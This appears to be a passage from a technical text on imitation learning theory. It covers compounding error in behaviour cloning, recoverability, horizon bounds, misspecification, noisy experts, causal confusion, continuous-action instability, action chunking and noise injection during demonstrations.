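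To see why, let $e_t$ be the probability that the copy would choose a different action at step $t$ of an expert episode. These probabilities average $\varepsilon$, so they add up to $\varepsilon H$. Now start the expert and the copy in the same state and give them the same luck. They follow the same path until they first disagree. The first disagreement can come at step $t$ only if the expert's own path contains one there, so its probability is at most $e_t$. From then on, the copy may lose the full reward of all $H - t + 1$ remaining steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

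$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} e_t\,(H-t+1) \le H\sum_{t=1}^{H} e_t = \varepsilon H^2.$$

One factor of $H$ comes from the number of chances to leave the expert's path, and the other from the number of steps over which a departure can do damage. If the errors are spread evenly over the episode, the first sum is only about half of $\varepsilon H^2$. It would reach the full amount only if all the errors came at the start.

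Suppose the copy on the two-state route strays with probability 0.001 at each on-route step and cannot return. Its loss is the number of steps that end off-route. The copy first strays at step $t$ with probability $0.001 \times 0.999^{t-1}$ and then spends $H - t + 1$ steps off-route. Summing over $t$ gives an expected loss of 4.9 for $H = 100$ and 18.8 for $H = 200$, so doubling the episode length nearly quadruples the loss. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses the same sum to explain the quadratic bound. The growth slows in very long episodes because the loss cannot exceed $H$; for $H = 2{,}000$, the expected loss is about 1,136.

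The same pattern appears in sequence prediction. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each output from the previous one. In training, the previous output is always correct, but in use it is the model's own prediction. For a training error rate of 0.001, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in a sequence of 100 outputs and 17.7 in a sequence of 200.

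### Recoverability

Mistakes do much less harm if the driver can undo them. Suppose the action follow leads from off-route back to the route, and the copy always takes it on the step after a mistake. Each mistake makes one step costly, and the expected total cost is about 0.1 for $H = 100$ and 0.2 for $H = 200$.

*Recoverability* is a bound $u$ on how much a single wrong action costs if the expert acts from then on. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell stated it for costs. For rewards, the condition is

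$$Q^{\pi_E}(s, \pi_E(s)) - Q^{\pi_E}(s, a) \le u$$

for every action $a$ and every state $s$ that the copy can reach. Here $Q^{\pi_E}$ counts only the rewards left in the episode. On the route, $u = 1$ if there is a way back and $u = H$ if there is none. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) describes this quantity as roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake.

Let $\varepsilon_{\hat\pi}$ be the rate at which the copy disagrees with the expert on the states that the *copy* visits. Ross and colleagues proved that

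$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le u H \varepsilon_{\hat\pi}.$$

In the proof, the copy drives for the first $t$ steps of an episode and the expert drives for the rest. Raising $t$ by one replaces a single expert action with a copied one, in a state that the copy has reached. If the two actions agree, nothing changes, and if they disagree, the result is worse by at most $u$. Going from $t = 0$, where the expert drives throughout, to $t = H$, where the copy does, takes $H$ such replacements.

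This bound doesn't apply directly to behaviour cloning, which makes errors rare only on the expert's states and doesn't limit the copy's error rate off-route. If the copy always chooses to stay off-route, the expected cost over 100 steps is 4.9, even when there is a way back. If it returns with probability 1/2 at each off-route step, a departure lasts two steps on average and the expected cost is about 0.2. A copy that never saw a recovery can therefore do badly even in an environment where the expert could easily recover. DAgger addresses this by collecting the expert's labels on states that the learner reaches.

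### Counting episodes instead of steps

The quadratic bound takes the error rate $\varepsilon$ as given, so it doesn't show how many recorded episodes are needed to reach that rate or how this number changes with the horizon. Ross and Bagnell used an example of a policy that errs at rate $\varepsilon$ to show that the bound is tight. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would not learn this policy, because in that example it would match the expert perfectly after a single recorded episode.

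In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra instead asked how the loss depends on the number of recorded episodes $n$. For a deterministic expert, they obtained a bound with no extra horizon factor. Their result assumes that the learner minimises *log loss*, the sum of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over all recorded steps. It also assumes realizability, meaning that the class $\Pi$ of candidate policies contains the expert's policy. All steps must share the same parameters to keep the size of the class from growing with the horizon.

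The proof treats a whole episode as one example. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the expert and the copy disagree at least once in an episode. This probability is the same whether the expert or the copy chooses the actions, because both take the same actions until the first disagreement and so reach the same states with the same probabilities. Recordings of the expert therefore give a direct estimate of how often the copy's own episodes will contain a disagreement, but not of how many disagreements they will contain, which also depends on what the copy does after the first one.

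The argument is shortest when every candidate policy is deterministic. The learner then picks a candidate that matches every recorded action. A candidate that disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\rho$ of episodes matches all $n$ recordings with probability $(1-\rho)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\rho n}$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every candidate that passes this test therefore has

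$$\rho \le \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidates, 10,000 recorded episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, the copy departs from the expert's path in at most 0.17% of episodes, whether episodes last 100 steps or 10,000.

Log loss extends the argument to candidates that choose actions at random. The probability of a recorded episode is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities do not depend on the policy. Minimising log loss therefore selects the policy that makes the recorded episodes, as wholes, most probable. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the resulting guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the distributions of episodes under the two policies satisfy

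$$D_{\mathrm H}^2 = \sum_\tau\left(\sqrt{P^{\hat\pi}(\tau)} - \sqrt{P^{\pi_E}(\tau)}\right)^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\tau$ is an episode and $D_{\mathrm H}$ is the *Hellinger distance*, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

To get from this distance to $\rho$, let $w(\tau)$ be the probability that the copy would choose every one of the expert's actions in the expert's episode $\tau$. Averaged over expert episodes, $1 - w$ is $\rho$ and $2(1-\sqrt w)$ is $D_{\mathrm H}^2$. Since $1 - w \le 2(1 - \sqrt w)$ for any probability $w$, it follows that $\rho \le D_{\mathrm H}^2$. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and $R$, a departure costs at most $R$, so

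$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le \rho R \le \frac{2R\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a task that the copy either completes or fails, $R = 1$ and the bound does not depend on the horizon $H$. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then $R = H$ and the loss grows in proportion to $H$, not to its square.

This result is compatible with the route calculation, which kept the error rate per step fixed while the episode became longer. The chance of ever straying then nearly doubled. If the number of recorded episodes stays fixed instead, the bound on the chance of ever straying does not change, so the allowed error rate per step falls as the episode grows:

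| Horizon | Error rate per step | Chance of ever straying | Expected costly steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 9.5% | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 18.1% | 18.8 |
| 200 | 0.0005 | 9.5% | 9.7 |

The error rate is plausibly lower in longer episodes because each recording contains more examples of the same policy. With that lower rate, doubling the horizon doubles the performance loss, as the newer bound predicts.

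### When quadratic dependence returns

Longer recordings don't help in this way if the expert follows a different rule at each step, because the learner then needs a separate policy for every step. If there are $|\Pi_1|$ candidates for each step, then $\log|\Pi| = H\log|\Pi_1|$, and with $R = H$ the bound is again quadratic in the horizon.

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable. For environments with $S$ states and a separate policy for each step, the expected loss of behaviour cloning is at most of order $SH^2/n$ when the expert is deterministic, and every learner has a loss of at least this order on some problem. The loss grows with $H^2$ because some states are missing from the recordings. Suppose the driver meets a randomly chosen junction at each step, and a wrong turn ruins the rest of the drive. The learner cannot use a recording of a junction at step 3 to decide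 what to do there at step 70. In the worst case, the driver therefore faces an unrecorded choice at each step with probability of order $S/n$. Over the episode this adds up to order $SH/n$, and each wrong guess can ruin up to $H$ steps. With one shared policy, all $nH$ recorded steps provide information about the same $S$ choices, so the probability per step falls to order $S/(nH)$ and the loss to order $SH/n$.

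The lower bound holds even if the learner can drive and ask the expert what to do in each state it visits. Asking teaches it the right action at junctions it visits in training, but it may still meet new ones in use. Knowing the exact transition probabilities helps more, because the learner can copy the recorded action wherever there is one, and elsewhere choose actions that bring the distribution of visited states close to the expert's. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that this reduces the loss to at most order $SH^{3/2}/n$, and that even then no learner can guarantee less than order $SH/n$. With 100 states, 100 steps and 100,000 recordings, and ignoring constants, $SH^2/n$ is a loss of 10 steps, $SH^{3/2}/n$ is 1 and $SH/n$ is 0.1.

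The number of recordings needed also grows with the square of the episode length when the expert acts at random and rewards accrue throughout the episode. Suppose the expert turns left at the first junction in half of all episodes, and the reward is 1 per step on the left road and zero on the right. The copy has to match the probability of turning left. Its estimate from 2,500 recordings is typically off by 0.01, which changes the average return over 100 steps by about 1. If the road is 200 steps long, the estimate must be twice as accurate to keep the typical change at 1, which takes 10,000 recordings.

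For a random expert, the bound is generally of order $R\sqrt{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n}$ when the distance is small, as Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. With $R = H$, the loss grows only linearly in $H$ for a given number of recordings, but the number of recordings needed for a given loss grows as $H^2$. For a deterministic expert, that number grows as $H$.

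### Experiments on the effect of the horizon

Foster, Block and Misra tested their prediction by cloning trained experts with recordings of different lengths. Two of their environments were Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and the Atari game BeamRider. Longer horizons did not make the copies worse when the number of episodes was the same and returns were rescaled to a common range. For language generation, they trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closes correctly. In such tasks, longer strings may require a more complicated policy, in which case the loss can grow through $\log|\Pi|$ even though the bound has no separate horizon factor.

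Walker2d has continuous actions, but its result does not hold for every task with continuous actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon in some of these tasks.

Later experiments found that the horizon had a strong effect when the learner had less information than the expert. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), Song, Rohatgi and colleagues trained experts that could observe the full state of a simulated walker, dog or humanoid. The learners received only the last three observations, which do not always determine the state. For horizons between 50 and 450 steps, they divided the loss by the horizon and by the learner's average error in predicting actions. This adjusted loss still grew strongly with the horizon for behavior cloning. It grew less for DAgger, probably because the expert can recover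 from mistakes in these tasks.

Song and colleagues contrast this with the results of Foster, Block and Misra in similar tasks, where the copies could represent the expert's policy. Song and colleagues suggest that *misspecification*, the failure of realizability, may be a more fundamental cause of horizon dependence than a shortage of recordings. Other differences between the two studies may also have contributed to the contrast.

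### After the first departure

Both bounds assume the worst case after the copy leaves the expert's path. In the quadratic bound, the copy may lose every remaining step, and in the newer one it may lose the whole reward $R$. The newer bound shows that departures become rare with enough recordings, but it does not show how accurate the copy is after a departure.

Consider two copies that each leave the route at least once in 9.5% of 100-step episodes. The first returns on the next step, while the second stays off the route even though it could return. The bound $\rho R$ is 9.5 costly steps for both, but on average the first takes 0.1 costly steps per episode and the second takes 4.9. More recordings of a perfect expert would lower both costs only by making departures rarer.

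A copy can therefore have a low average loss without having learned anything about off-route states. In the example with a million candidates, a copy that leaves the route in at most 0.17% of episodes could still choose wrongly in every off-route state it meets. This would have little effect as long as episodes start where the expert's did. If another driver pushed the car off the route, or if the car started there, neither bound would apply. The imitation-only driving system of Goff and colleagues usually failed when it had to steer back from a small initial offset.

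### When the copy cannot match the expert

Realizability fails whenever the expert uses information that the learner lacks. Suppose the learner's sensor reports the wrong state with probability 0.001 at each step, every state requires a different action, and the next state is random, so earlier readings don't help. No amount of data can bring the copy's error rate below about 0.001 per step. The original route calculation with a fixed error rate therefore applies, and the loss can grow with $H^2$.

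Song and colleagues proved that in such an environment the learner's chance of departing from the expert's behaviour grows in proportion to the horizon until it becomes large, however many past observations the learner uses. If the state instead changes deterministically, successive readings give more and more evidence about the state, and errors occur mainly in the first few steps. A learner that uses the whole history correctly then loses an expected fraction of the reward that is at most proportional to the sensor's error rate, regardless of the horizon.

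Log loss can make misspecification worse. For example, suppose a learner has two candidate policies. One matches the expert in 99.9% of episodes but gives probability zero to an action that the expert takes in the rest. The other always acts at random. Among 10,000 recorded episodes, about ten contain the action to which the first policy gives probability zero, so its log loss is infinite and the learner picks the random policy.

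Rohatgi and colleagues studied whether better methods can avoid this. They measured the gap by an approximation factor, which is the ratio of the learned policy's squared Hellinger distance from the expert to that of the best candidate policy, given unlimited data. With ordinary log loss, this factor can be arbitrarily large. They reduced it to about the horizon $H$ by smoothing the loss and using a special form of cross-validation, but the smoothing requires the expert's action probabilities as well as its actions. So if the best candidate has a squared distance of 0.0001 and the horizon is 1,000, the learned policy's squared distance may be around 0.1.

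They also proved that no method that sums a separate loss for each step can do fundamentally better, even if it queries the expert interactively. An estimator that compares candidates on whole episodes keeps the factor constant, so the recordings contain enough information to avoid the growth. But this estimator requires an impractical search over pairs of policies. For a simple class of sequence models, Rohatgi and colleagues showed under a standard cryptographic assumption that every efficient algorithm has a factor that grows with the horizon in the worst case. With only two possible actions, more computation can reduce the factor from about $H$ to about $H/K$ for any fixed $K$.

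A learner that cannot represent the expert's policy may still be able to represent how good each action is. For example, an expert may choose between two equally good routes for reasons too complicated for a small network to reproduce, but the network can still learn that both routes are good. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) shows that a learner can take advantage of this by learning the expert's value function, provided it can also interact with the expert. In the paper's experiments with progressively smaller networks, combining value functions with interaction worked better than using either alone.

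### When the expert is noisy

Another assumption fails if the recordings come from a worse policy than the one the learner should match. Sriraman and colleagues consider an expert that follows a good policy but, with probability $\eta$ at each step, takes an action from a noise distribution instead. The recordings include the noisy actions and their consequences but don't mark which actions were noise. The learner has to match the return the expert would get without the noise.

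In the worst case, the number of recordings this requires grows as $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, even if the learner knows the noise level and distribution. With 5% noise, only one 100-step episode in 169 is noise-free, and one 200-step episode in about 28,500. Recordings with early noise may contain nothing about the later states on the good policy's path. Importance sampling has the same weakness because it also depends on complete episodes in which every action was right.

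Interaction reduces the number of rounds needed for a loss of at most $\alpha$ to at most order $H^2\log(|\Pi|)/(\alpha^2(1-\eta)^2)$. The learner can act without noise, so it reaches the later states and collects noisy labels there. Label noise makes each choice harder to learn but no longer prevents the learner from seeing those states.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this on language models. In one task, a model learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 from an expert that got 20% of the steps wrong. In another, the model learned to solve school mathematics problems from a teacher whose word choices the researchers had made much more random than usual. Their interactive method clearly outperformed cloning when the experts were noisy and did about as well as cloning when they were clean. This may help explain why language models often learn better when a teacher scores their own attempts, even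 if they could represent the teacher's policy exactly.

### Causal confusion

An imitation policy can also predict the expert's actions accurately for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving a learner more information can make its policy worse. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. If the learner can see the dashboard, it may learn to brake when the light is on. With only the road in view, it has to find the real reasons for braking, such as a pedestrian ahead.

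The error is hard to detect in recordings. In a one-minute drive with 1,200 steps, the expert might brake ten times for 60 steps each. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong at the first step of each braking period and at the first step after it. That makes 20 errors, so the rule predicts 98.3% of the expert's actions correctly. But a car that follows it never brakes, because the light comes on only when the car is already braking.

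A learner that receives its own previous action as an input can learn to repeat it, since successive expert actions are usually similar. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) reproduced this failure in simulated control tasks by adding the previous action to the observations. Standard cloning and several other imitation methods performed poorly, while a method that planned ahead at run time was much more robust.

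The whole-episode argument explains why high accuracy per step is misleading here. The light-based rule matches the expert at 98.3% of steps, but it disagrees with the expert at some point in every episode that contains braking, so $\rho = 1$ for those episodes. If the class contains the expert's policy, that policy will have a lower log loss than the light-based rule given enough recordings. A copy that matched the expert at *every* recorded step, including the start of each braking period, could rely partly on the light without harm, as long as the starting states and the environment stayed the same. Causal confusion is therefore a danger when there are too few recordings, when training does not find the best candidate, or when the learner cannot observe what made the expert brake.

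In that last case, more recordings do not solve the problem. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. If the learner cannot see the hazard, the light may still be the best predictor of braking in the recordings, even though it is useless for deciding when to start braking. de Haan and colleagues proposed finding the right inputs by intervention, either by letting candidate policies act in the environment or by querying the expert. A single drive with the light-based rule would reveal the error, because the car would fail to brake at the first hazard.

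## Why expert data can be insufficient when actions are continuous

The whole-episode guarantee for behaviour cloning depends on the probability $\rho$ that the copy and the expert choose different actions at least once in an episode. With discrete actions, this probability can be tiny. With continuous actions such as steering angles, it is usually 1, because turning the wheel by 3.128 degrees when the expert turns it by 3.127 counts as a different action. The guarantee then allows the copy to lose the entire reward.

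Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie formalize this problem in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. Suppose the expert's action is an unknown function of a single number between 0 and 1, and changes no faster than that number does. From $n$ exact examples, a learner can predict the expert's action with an average error of about $1/n$. In the worst case, however, it has zero probability of matching the expert's action exactly, for every $n$. Log loss does not help, because the guarantee for log-loss cloning also depends on exact agreement.

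Rounding each steering angle to one of 256 values would make exact agreement possible again. But the car would then steer slightly differently from the expert, and more recordings would not reduce this difference. With or without rounding, the copy constantly makes small errors, and its performance depends on whether the system amplifies or dampens them.

### Systems that absorb small errors

In control theory, *exponential incremental stability* means that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. Take two runs of the same system, one with states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, the other with $s'_t$ and $a'_t$. The system is stable in this sense if there are constants $\beta \ge 1$ and $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 such that, for any two runs,

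$$\|s_{t+1} - s'_{t+1}\| \le \beta\lambda^t\,\|s_1 - s'_1\| + \beta\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\|a_k - a'_k\|.$$

The first term is the remaining effect of the difference in starting states, and the sum adds up the remaining effects of the differences in actions. For runs that start in the same state, $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.8$ give the earlier example of a car pulled back to the lane centre, where errors of 1 centimetre per step never add up to more than 5 centimetres. A larger $\beta$ allows differences to grow for a while before they shrink.

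A system is *open-loop stable* if the inequality holds for actions fixed in advance, and *closed-loop stable* under a policy if it holds while the policy responds to the state. In the closed-loop case, $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are disturbances added to the policy's actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes incremental stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability.

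Small imitation errors cause only small losses if the system is closed-loop stable under the *copy*. Let the training error be the average distance between the copy's and the expert's actions on the expert's states, summed over an episode. For costs that change gradually with the state and action, Simchowitz and colleagues show that the copy's loss is then at most $\beta(2+L)/(1-\lambda)$ times the training error, where $L$ limits how fast the copy's action changes with the state. But expert recordings only show stability under the expert, so a learner that does not know the dynamics cannot check whether its own policy also keeps the system stable.

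### What expert recordings cannot guarantee

The main result of Simchowitz and colleagues concerns problems that look easy. The system is open-loop stable, it is also closed-loop stable under the expert, and both the expert and the dynamics are smooth and deterministic. The learner has to return a "simple" policy, meaning one that responds smoothly to the current state alone and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. In these problems, a learner can bring the training error down to order $\varepsilon_n$, which shrinks as a power of the number of recordings $n$. Yet for every learner that returns simple policies, there is a problem in the family where its expected loss is at least of order

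$$\min\left\{1.05^H\,\varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

where $M$ limits how sharply the copy's response can bend.

The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200 steps. If $\varepsilon_n = 1/n$, the number of recordings needed to keep this bound constant doubles every 14 steps. The result holds however the learner uses the recordings, so it applies to both offline reinforcement learning and cloning, even if the learner knows the costs. For a broader class of policies, whose randomness may vary with the state, the loss either still grows exponentially with $H$ or shrinks more slowly with $n$ than the training error.

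The problem is worse if the system need not be open-loop stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\min\{2^H\varepsilon_n, 1\}$ for every method that learns from expert recordings alone, including methods that return erratic policies or policies with memory. At that rate, an error of one in a billion reaches order 1 after 30 steps. Their construction needs a state with at least 43 dimensions for a horizon of 100, and the problem can be solved for some unstable systems with only one dimension. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) gives an example from physics, in which errors grow exponentially under a controller cloned from expert recordings.

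Plain behaviour cloning works if the expert's recordings are sufficiently spread out. Recordings from both sides of the expert's path show how the expert's action changes with the state, which recordings of the path alone may not. At every step after the first, the expert's states must have a smooth probability density that covers all directions around the path, and they must rarely fall near the edge of the region where the density is smooth. If the expert also keeps the system stable, and the expert and learned policies are both smooth, a small enough training error leads to a loss that grows only linearly with the horizon, apart from a small term for states near the edge. This holds even if the system is not open-loop stable.

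Rounding continuous actions to a finite set does not remove the need for conditions on the system and the policy. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the harm from rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable around the expert's behaviour and the rounded policy assigns similar action probabilities to similar states. They also show that errors can still grow exponentially even if the policy's actions change gradually with the state.

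### Two systems that the recordings cannot tell apart

The proof for open-loop stable systems uses a pair of systems whose experts produce identical recordings. The state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the learner controls both through $a_x$ and $a_y$. For one choice of the constants in the proof, the next values are:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next $x$ | $1.4x + 0.6y + a_x$ | $-0.9x + 0.6y + a_x$ |
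| Next $y$ | $-0.6x + 0.2y + a_y$ | $0.2y + a_y$ |
| Expert's $a_x$ | $-1.4x - 0.6y$ | $0.9x - 0.6y$ |
| Expert's $a_y$ | $0.6x$ | $0$ |

Both systems are stable when no action is applied. In system 1, $x$ would grow by 40% per step on its own, but a positive $x$ lowers $y$, which then brings $x$ back down. In system 2, $x$ changes sign and shrinks by 10% at every step.

If every recording in this part of the state space starts at $x = 0$, both experts choose $a_x = -0.6y$ and $a_y = 0$, and in both systems $x$ stays at zero while $y$ shrinks to a fifth of its value. We therefore can't tell which system produced the recordings, however many we have.

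A smooth copy that matches the experts must also choose $a_x = -0.6y$ when $x = 0$. For small deviations, its action is therefore roughly $a_x = kx - 0.6y$, where the recordings do not determine $k$. The term $-0.6y$ cancels the influence of $y$ on $x$, which is exactly what kept system 1 stable. From then on, each step multiplies $x$ by $1.4 + k$ in system 1 and by $-0.9 + k$ in system 2:

| Copy's response | $k$ | Factor in system 1 | Factor in system 2 |
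|---|---|---|---|
| Same as expert 1 | −1.4 | 0 | −2.3 |
| Same as expert 2 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Best compromise | −0.25 | 1.15 | −1.15 |

System 1 is stable only if $k$ is below −0.4, and system 2 only if $k$ is above −0.1, so no value satisfies both. Even with the best compromise, a deviation grows more than a thousandfold in 50 steps. The learner could keep both systems stable by doing nothing, but then it would not imitate the expert, whose action is $-0.6y$.

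A learner could copy these linear experts exactly from a few recordings, so $x$ would not deviate. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore add a second region, where half of all episodes start. In this region, the expert's action follows an unknown curve and takes the state exactly to zero. The learner misses by an amount of order $\varepsilon_n$, which leaves a small nonzero $x$ that its later actions may amplify. The recordings don't show how to correct this error because the expert never makes it.

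Policies that are not simple can avoid this failure. An imitating policy that alternates between $k = -1.4$ and $k = 0.9$ brings $x$ to zero within two steps in either system, and the deviation grows by a factor of at most 2.3 before then. A policy with memory could identify the system from how $x$ responds to one action. Both solutions are tailored to the construction, but in simulations of the hard problem, more flexible methods common in robotics also did better than ordinary cloning. The cloned policy's errors in use rose during training even as its error on held-out recordings fell. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy, because they did not depend on the state and the system damped their effects.

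### Why a density ratio is the wrong test

In both systems above, the expert's concentrability coefficient is 1, the best possible value, but the policy trained to copy the expert still fails in at least one of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that theorists need a stronger notion of coverage for continuous control.

The copy's coefficient is no better as a test. All recordings near the origin have $x = 0$, so a copy that arrives there with any deviation, however small, has an infinite coefficient, whether the deviation vanishes at the next step or more than doubles. The coefficient is a ratio of frequencies and does not measure distance, so a state one millimetre from the recorded path counts the same as one a kilometre away.

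The linear-feature measure of coverage is more informative here because it is infinite when the recordings never vary in the direction of $x$. However, it could also wrongly indicate a problem in directions where the system quickly damps every error. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding noise to the actions the expert executes can provide enough variation without exploring every direction.

Stability around the path therefore matters more than how often the path appears in the data. If a small change in an action changes the copy's value function $Q^{\hat\pi}$ by at most $L_Q$ times the size of that change, the loss is at most $L_Q$ times the training error. $L_Q$ is moderate if the copy is stable, but if deviations grow by 15% per step, a tiny difference in one action can matter a great deal 50 steps later.

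### Acting for several steps before looking again

Many robot policies use *action chunking*, which means they predict a sequence of actions from one observation and execute several of them before observing again. In the example above, the error grows because the copy responds wrongly to the state. Chunking may therefore slow that growth by making the policy respond to the state less often, even though the robot ignores what happens between observations.

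During a chunk of fixed actions, an open-loop stable system shrinks the deviation without correction. With $\beta = 5$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, a deviation is certain to be smaller after 16 steps than at the start. The chunk must be somewhat longer than this because the copy chose its actions in response to a state that already deviated. Zhang and colleagues prove that a sufficient length grows only with the logarithm of $\beta$ and of the copy's sensitivity to the state. With chunks of that length, the total squared distance between the copy's and the expert's trajectories is at most a constant times the squared training error, whatever the horizon.

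The theorem applies to imitators that act as if simulating a policy in an internal model. The model can be wrong, but the policy must keep it stable, a requirement that Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. The imitator must also execute the chunk of actions it predicts, because replanning after the first action does not avoid the lower bound. On Tool Hang, a simulated task that requires precise insertion, success depended much more on the number of actions executed than on the number predicted. Such tasks are open-loop stable because controllers move the robot arm to each commanded position. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without this stability, chunking severely hurt performance.

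*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) disputes how much this mechanism matters in practice and argues that chunks mainly help policies with short memories imitate people. A person may pause for a second before grasping an object, and a policy that sees only the last two camera frames cannot tell how long it has been pausing. It may wait forever or switch back and forth between two plans. Executing a chunk carries the policy past the ambiguous moment.

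In four simulated tasks, policies with two frames of memory that learned from people did best when they executed several actions before replanning. When they learned from automated experts whose actions depended only on what the policy could see, they did best by replanning after every action. In a furniture assembly task with only 100 demonstrations from such an expert, executing four actions at a time worked best, which suggests that compounding error mattered. This advantage disappeared with 200 or more demonstrations. A longer memory also removed most of the need to execute several actions at a time. With 1,000 demonstrations from a scripted expert that imitated human pauses and repeated movements, the best long-memory policies succeeded in 93.2% of attempts while executing fewer than four actions at a time. The best short-memory policy executed six at a time and succeeded in 90.6%.

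Zeng and colleagues suggest that the Tool Hang result may reflect the small training set. Another possible reason is that the expert in that experiment succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs can make the demonstrated behaviour depend on the past. The theorem concerns the worst case, so these results don't contradict it. They suggest that, with enough data, the copies in these tasks responded well enough to small deviations for frequent feedback to help.

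Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that human pauses explained only part of the benefit of chunking. On some tasks, chunking helped considerably even though the current observation predicted the demonstrator's actions about as well as earlier observations did. These tasks had 50 demonstrations each, few enough for compounding error to matter, according to Zeng and colleagues' results.

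Lazzati and colleagues also tested policies that choose a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. For smooth deterministic systems, they prove the same worst-case bound for a delay of $k$ steps as for chunks of $k$ actions: errors grow by a factor of order $(k+1)^{H/k}$, compared with $2^H$ for a policy that uses the current observation. With $H = 100$ and $k = 10$, this reduces the factor from about $10^{30}$ to $2.6 \times 10^{10}$, which is still enormous. An older observation helps because the robot had drifted less when it was made. Success rates in simulation were as follows:

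| Tasks | Current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

A fixed delay was enough on Libero-90 but not on Tool Hang, where drawing a new random delay for each action closed most of the remaining gap. Lazzati and colleagues infer that chunking also works like an ensemble, because it combines predictions made from observations of different ages.

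The stability assumption may often fail. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added small errors to single actions in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and measured whether the deviations grew. In most states, the result was too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, growth was more common than decay when the robot continued with fixed actions, and replanning rarely turned clear growth into clear decay. But the measurements covered at most 24 steps, and most of the growth came early. A stable system with a large $\beta$ can also show early growth, so early growth alone does not rule out the stability the theorem requires.

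### Training for stability directly

Instead of changing how often the policy looks, a learner can penalise responses that would make deviations grow. Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024), in *Stable-BC*, add such a penalty to behaviour cloning. For each recorded state $s$, they approximate how a small deviation $z$ from that state would change over time by the linear equation $\dot z = A_s z$. The matrix $A_s$ depends on the dynamics and on how the policy's action changes with the state. If all its eigenvalues $\sigma_i$ have negative real parts, small deviations die out. The training loss is

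$$\sum_{(s,a)}\left[\|\pi(s) - a\|^2 + w\sum_i \max\{0, \operatorname{Re}\sigma_i(A_s)\}\right],$$

where the weight $w$ balances imitation against stability. With too much emphasis on stability, the robot may settle in one place instead of completing the task.

Computing $A_s$ requires knowledge of the dynamics, but the lower bounds apply to learners without that knowledge. In the example with two systems, a learner that knew it was in system 1 could rule out every $k$ above −0.4. Mehta and colleagues assume an accurate model of the robot's own movement but not necessarily of its surroundings. Without a model of the surroundings, they apply the penalty only to the robot's own part of the state and train the policy to react less strongly to changes elsewhere. This limits how far the robot strays if its surroundings stay close to those in the recordings. Their method outperformed standard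 cloning in simulations and in a simplified game of air hockey with a real robot arm.

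## Adding noise while the expert demonstrates

Penalising unstable responses requires a model of the dynamics. A learner without one can get the missing information from the expert, if something pushes the expert slightly off course during recording. In *noise injection*, software does the pushing. At each step of an episode:

1. The expert sees the state $s_t$ and chooses the action $a_t = \pi_E(s_t)$.
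2. The system executes $a_t + \sigma z_t$, where $z_t$ is random and $\sigma$ sets the size of the disturbance.
3. The dataset stores the state $s_t$ with the undisturbed choice $a_t$ as its label.
4. The disturbed action leads to the next state, and the expert chooses again from there.

Behaviour cloning then runs as usual on the stored pairs. A disturbance takes the system to a state the expert would have avoided, and the expert's next action is a labelled example of how to recover. Nobody has to run the learner's policy or ask the expert about the states that policy reaches.

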